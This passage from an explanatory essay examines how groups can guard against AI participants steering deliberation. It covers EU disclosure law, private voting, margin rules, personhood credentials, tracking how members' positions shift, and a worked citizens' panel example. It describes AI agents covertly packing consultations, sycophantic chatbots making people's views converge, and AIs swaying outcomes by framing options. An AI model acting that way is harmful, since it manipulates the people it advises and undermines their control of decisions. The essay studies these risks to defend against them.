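In the European Union, disclosure is already a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Under Article 50(1), companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people must design them to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. This includes companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

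Reports of delays to the AI Act mostly concern provisions other than Article 50. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 50 had one short grace period, until 2 December 2026, for putting machine-readable marks on content from systems already on the market.

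The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. An AI agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The supplier who secretly adds five agents to a consultation would therefore have to make each agent name the supplier. A general notice that a website uses AI is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant".

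Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, but it gives the example of an in-house assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. A company committee using such a tool might therefore receive no notice.

Several routes to influence fall outside Article 50(1):

- A person can review an AI's text and send it as their own. Officials reading the responses to the EU tobacco consultation would have no right under this provision to know which ones an AI had drafted.
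- Transcription tools do not count as interacting with people, in the Commission's view.
- A member who takes private advice from an AI knows what it is, but the provision does not oblige that member to tell colleagues.
- The AI Act excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. A covert experiment could therefore comply with Article 50 and still violate research ethics.

Article 50(4) also requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. None of these provisions limits how many AI agents may join a group or how much they may say.

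### Private judgements before discussion and a count afterwards

If members write down their views before a discussion and vote privately after it, they face less pressure to agree and nobody has to guess how many people are on each side. The evidence is better for the private vote. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reviews versions of the Asch experiment in which some people answered aloud and others privately. In one version, people gave the group's wrong answer in 43% of trials when speaking aloud but in 12.5% when answering privately. People who faced no group pressure made errors in 1% of trials. In another version, privacy reduced conformity from 58% to 33%.

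The people who answered privately had already heard the others, so the conformity that remained presumably came from real doubt about their own judgement. A private vote can remove outward compliance but cannot undo persuasion. Sowden and colleagues also point out that people who answered privately while everyone else spoke may have felt like outsiders and resisted the group, which would exaggerate the benefit of privacy.

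Private answers may matter more when a senior person is present. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, people moved further towards the preferences of a higher-ranking partner when their answers were public. Group members might respond similarly to an AI that the chief executive has praised, though the experiment did not test this.

The written judgements at the start preserve what members thought before anyone tried to persuade them. Showing everyone the tally would reveal a quiet majority to neutral members, but in the Copenhagen quiz, showing people the popular answer made groups do much worse when most people were wrong. The chair could reveal the members' reasons first and the tally later.

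These measures have drawbacks. People who have written down their view may be slower to change it when they hear a good argument. Secret votes also make it harder to hold a board member responsible for a bad decision.

Groups can also require more than a bare majority. Sueur and colleagues favour rules under which one option must lead by a set margin. They cite ants, which accept a smaller quorum for a new nest in an emergency than when they have time. If an option must lead by five votes, an AI that sways one or two members can rarely push a proposal through by itself. It can block one more easily, because a margin rule favours the status quo. Sueur and colleagues acknowledge that a minority can exploit a supermajority rule to prevent change.

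### Different models and less shared advice

Using different models is a safeguard against correlated mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. With five advisers, this rises to 84%. People benefit less than this from real advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict outcomes such as a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from AI panels. Panels of three helped more than a single adviser, but panels of five brought no further gain.

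When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were small statistical models trained on the same data. A language model wrote their explanations, and each participant decided alone. The results support including a second opinion but do not show how a committee would respond to rival language models. Models from different companies may also share many habits, as in the comparison of two coding agents.

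Members' private use of AI is harder to control. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 25% of the plans people wrote after receiving AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of the plans people wrote without advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people's choices converge, contrary to what 82% of 249 surveyed experts had expected from an AI that tends to agree with its users.

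A chair cannot stop members from consulting AI on their phones at home, but can ask for their views before the topic reaches the agenda and present one AI briefing to the whole group so that everyone knows where its arguments came from. Splitting a large group into small ones may also help. Sueur and colleagues cite research in which small groups each discussed a question and agreed on an answer, and the average of their answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial opinions. Separate groups keep a talkative member from reaching everyone, but a model that all the groups consult can still influence them all.

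### Checking that each seat belongs to one person

Online, one operator may control many accounts in the same discussion. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prevent this without making people reveal who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one digital credential. The person can use it to open an account on a forum, but neither the forum nor the issuer can trace that person's activity elsewhere.

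*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains how this might work with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a state identity document. The issuer then signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, a technique called a blind signature. The person uses up one token to enter a website, which can check the signature but cannot learn whose token it was.

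The limit is not yet secure because it applies to each pseudonym, and current wallet rules let a user delete one and create another. Even with a strict limit, people can lend or sell their tokens, and a website cannot tell a rented token from one its owner is using. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about such credentials in general. But under a strict limit, someone who wanted a hundred seats would still need a hundred willing people, as Resnick's objector did.

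A credential also does not show who wrote a message. Every user of the tobacco company's writing tool could have been a verified person. Adler and colleagues also warn that credentials could exclude people who cannot get one, discourage free speech if people doubt their privacy, and give issuers too much power. Credentials may be worth these drawbacks for an open mailing list or a public consultation, but they offer little to a committee of colleagues.

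### Recording how positions moved

A record of members' positions does not prevent steering, but it can help to detect it. Chen and colleagues measured how far each side moved towards the other's starting point, and a committee could do something similar with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Let x₀ be a member's position before the discussion, x₁ the position afterwards and a the AI participants' average opening position. The member's movement towards the AI is

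|x₀ − a| − |x₁ − a|

If the AI participants start at 80 and a member moves from 20 to 50, the member's distance from the AI's starting position falls from 60 points to 30, so the result is 30 points. The AI may have caused this movement, but a colleague with a good argument could have too.

Parallel groups without AI can help distinguish between these explanations if people are assigned to groups at random. But running them is expensive, and most committees decide a given question only once. An organisation that runs many similar panels could compare them, though members would lose some privacy. Even then, the comparison would miss any influence that chatbots used at home had already had on the groups without AI.

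### A citizens' panel of 24

Suppose a town asks a panel of 24 whether to close its main street to cars. Twenty-one members are residents chosen by lot and three are AI participants, the same numbers as in the group with the lowest share of agents in Chen's study. The table shows where each safeguard would apply.

| Stage | What the organisers do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Draw residents by lot and check each person's identity. Choose AI participants from three companies and test them together. | Packed seats and shared leanings |
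| Before the first meeting | Ask residents for a private judgement and their reasons, before any contact with the panel's AI participants. | Loss of residents' own starting views |
| Opening round | Label each AI with its model and operator. Let all the residents speak first. | Mistaken identity and an early lead for the AI |
| Small tables | Seat one AI at each of three tables and none at the fourth. Limit repetition and speaking time. | Local concentration and inflated popularity |
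| Full discussion | List every objection and require a checkable answer. Have a resident draft the final question. | Pressure without evidence, and AI control of the wording |
| Decision | Count residents' private votes. | Outward compliance and a bloc of AI votes |
| Afterwards | Compare first and final positions, and compare the panel with similar panels that had no AI. | Undetected steering |

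At the start, nine residents privately favour closing the street, six oppose it and six are undecided. The three AI participants all oppose it, despite coming from different companies. If each AI spoke three times as much as each resident, they would supply 30% of what the panel heard, so the limit on speaking time matters even with only three AIs on the panel.

After the discussion, two of the undecided residents vote for the closure and four against. The proposal passes by 11 votes to 10. If the AI participants had also voted, it would have failed by 13 to 11. Excluding them changes the result here because the residents are almost evenly divided.

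The undecided residents moved towards the AI's position, but this is weak evidence of steering. If each of the six had tossed a coin, four or more would have voted against the closure 34% of the time. To detect a shift of this size reliably, the town would need about 23 panels with AI and 23 without, or more because residents on the same panel influence each other. The table without an AI has only six people, so it cannot substitute for the panels without AI.

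A small town cannot afford 46 parallel panels and could leave those to a national programme. It could still check identities, collect private judgements and hold a residents-only vote at little cost.

### When the determined minority is right

Suppose one of the panel's residents is a retired engineer who insists that the diversion route crosses a bridge too weak for lorries. The engineer won't compromise, and has no reason to. Adding neutral residents, limiting how persistently people can argue, or discounting those who refuse to change their position would all weaken this objection, just as they would weaken one from someone who merely likes driving to the shops.

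Sueur and colleagues discuss software that could measure how much each participant's position changes between rounds, identify those who refuse to move towards a consensus and reduce their weight in the next round. They argue that such people show they are not looking for agreement, and that small minorities could otherwise block any progress. But measuring movement does not show why someone held their position, so the software would discount the engineer along with everyone else who holds firm.

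They compare this with honeybee scouts, which dance less vigorously for a site each time they return to the swarm. All scouts gradually stop dancing, including those that favour the winning site, but scouts for poorer sites stop sooner. The analogy supports a gentler rule, under which a committee could limit how often any participant repeats an argument but leave the weight of their vote unchanged.

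The weight a group gives a determined member can affect how often the group is right. Suppose ten members of a committee are each right 60% of the time and an eleventh, the expert, is right 90% of the time. If they judge independently and their votes count equally, the majority is right 81% of the time. The best weight for a vote is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's chance of being right. This gives the expert about 5.4 times the weight of an ordinary member, and the weighted vote is right 91% of the time.

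If the eleventh member instead only sounds like an expert and is right 60% of the time like everyone else, the extra weight reduces the committee's accuracy from 75% to 66%. The gain from recognising a real expert and the loss from trusting a false one are both about nine percentage points, so extra weight improves accuracy on average only if more than about half of the committee's apparent experts are real. This condition may be hard to meet, because people judge expertise partly by confidence and an AI can sound confident about almost anything.

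A committee can often check a claim instead of deciding whom to trust. The town, for example, can look up the bridge's weight limit. If the engineer is right, that one document should change more minds than any number of extra votes. The same test works when an AI raises the objection, provided that the panel checks the document and doesn't just judge how fluent the explanation is. Because an AI can produce plausible reasons with almost no effort, the chair should ask how anyone could verify an objection, as well as whether it adds anything new.

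Checking takes time, and some correct objections rest on experience that nobody can document. A minority should therefore be able to attach its reasons to the decision, and the group should say what evidence would make it reconsider. If the engineer loses the vote because nobody can find the records, the town could survey the bridge before the diversion starts.

Residents can't settle questions of value by consulting a document. Some will care more about quiet streets and others about convenient parking, and how strongly they care may deserve some weight. An AI participant has no such stake, so its persistence should count for less on these questions than a resident's.

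### Keeping AI in the discussion and out of the decision

The argument for keeping AI participants is that they can raise facts and objections that people miss. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which groups shared more information when a language model facilitated, with no effect on cohesion. Sueur and colleagues report that a system combining human judgements with an algorithm modelled on animal swarms outperformed either people or machines alone on a variety of tasks. The devil's advocate experiment and the trial with analysts also suggest that AI can improve people's work.

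A group that banned AI would lose these benefits, and its members could still consult it privately. An AI is easier to correct when it speaks openly, at someone's request, than in private.

The argument for excluding AI from the decision rests partly on responsibility. Residents have to live with the closed street, and voters can remove a councillor who supported it, but an AI participant doesn't live with the result and can't be voted out. An operator can also add more agents cheaply, so giving each agent a vote favours whoever runs the most. Sueur and colleagues discuss a related proposal for bots that would infer people's political preferences and vote on their behalf, and warn that such bots could make manipulation easier. If many residents delegated their votes to one model, it could control a large bloc without holding a seat.

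A group loses little by letting an AI join the discussion without counting its vote. On a purely factual question, there is a serious argument that an AI which is right 90% of the time deserves a vote more than a resident who is right 60% of the time. But the AI's vote would change the result only when the others were almost evenly divided, and most of its useful knowledge can reach the decision through the discussion, where a good reason can change many votes.

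For the same reason, taking away the AI's vote removes only a small part of its influence. As the trial with analysts suggested, an AI that frames the options could decide the outcome without voting, and so could one that writes the final summary. A group that wants people to make the decision should have people do both tasks and break any ties. The AI can still comment on a draft, and members can accept or reject its comments in front of each other.
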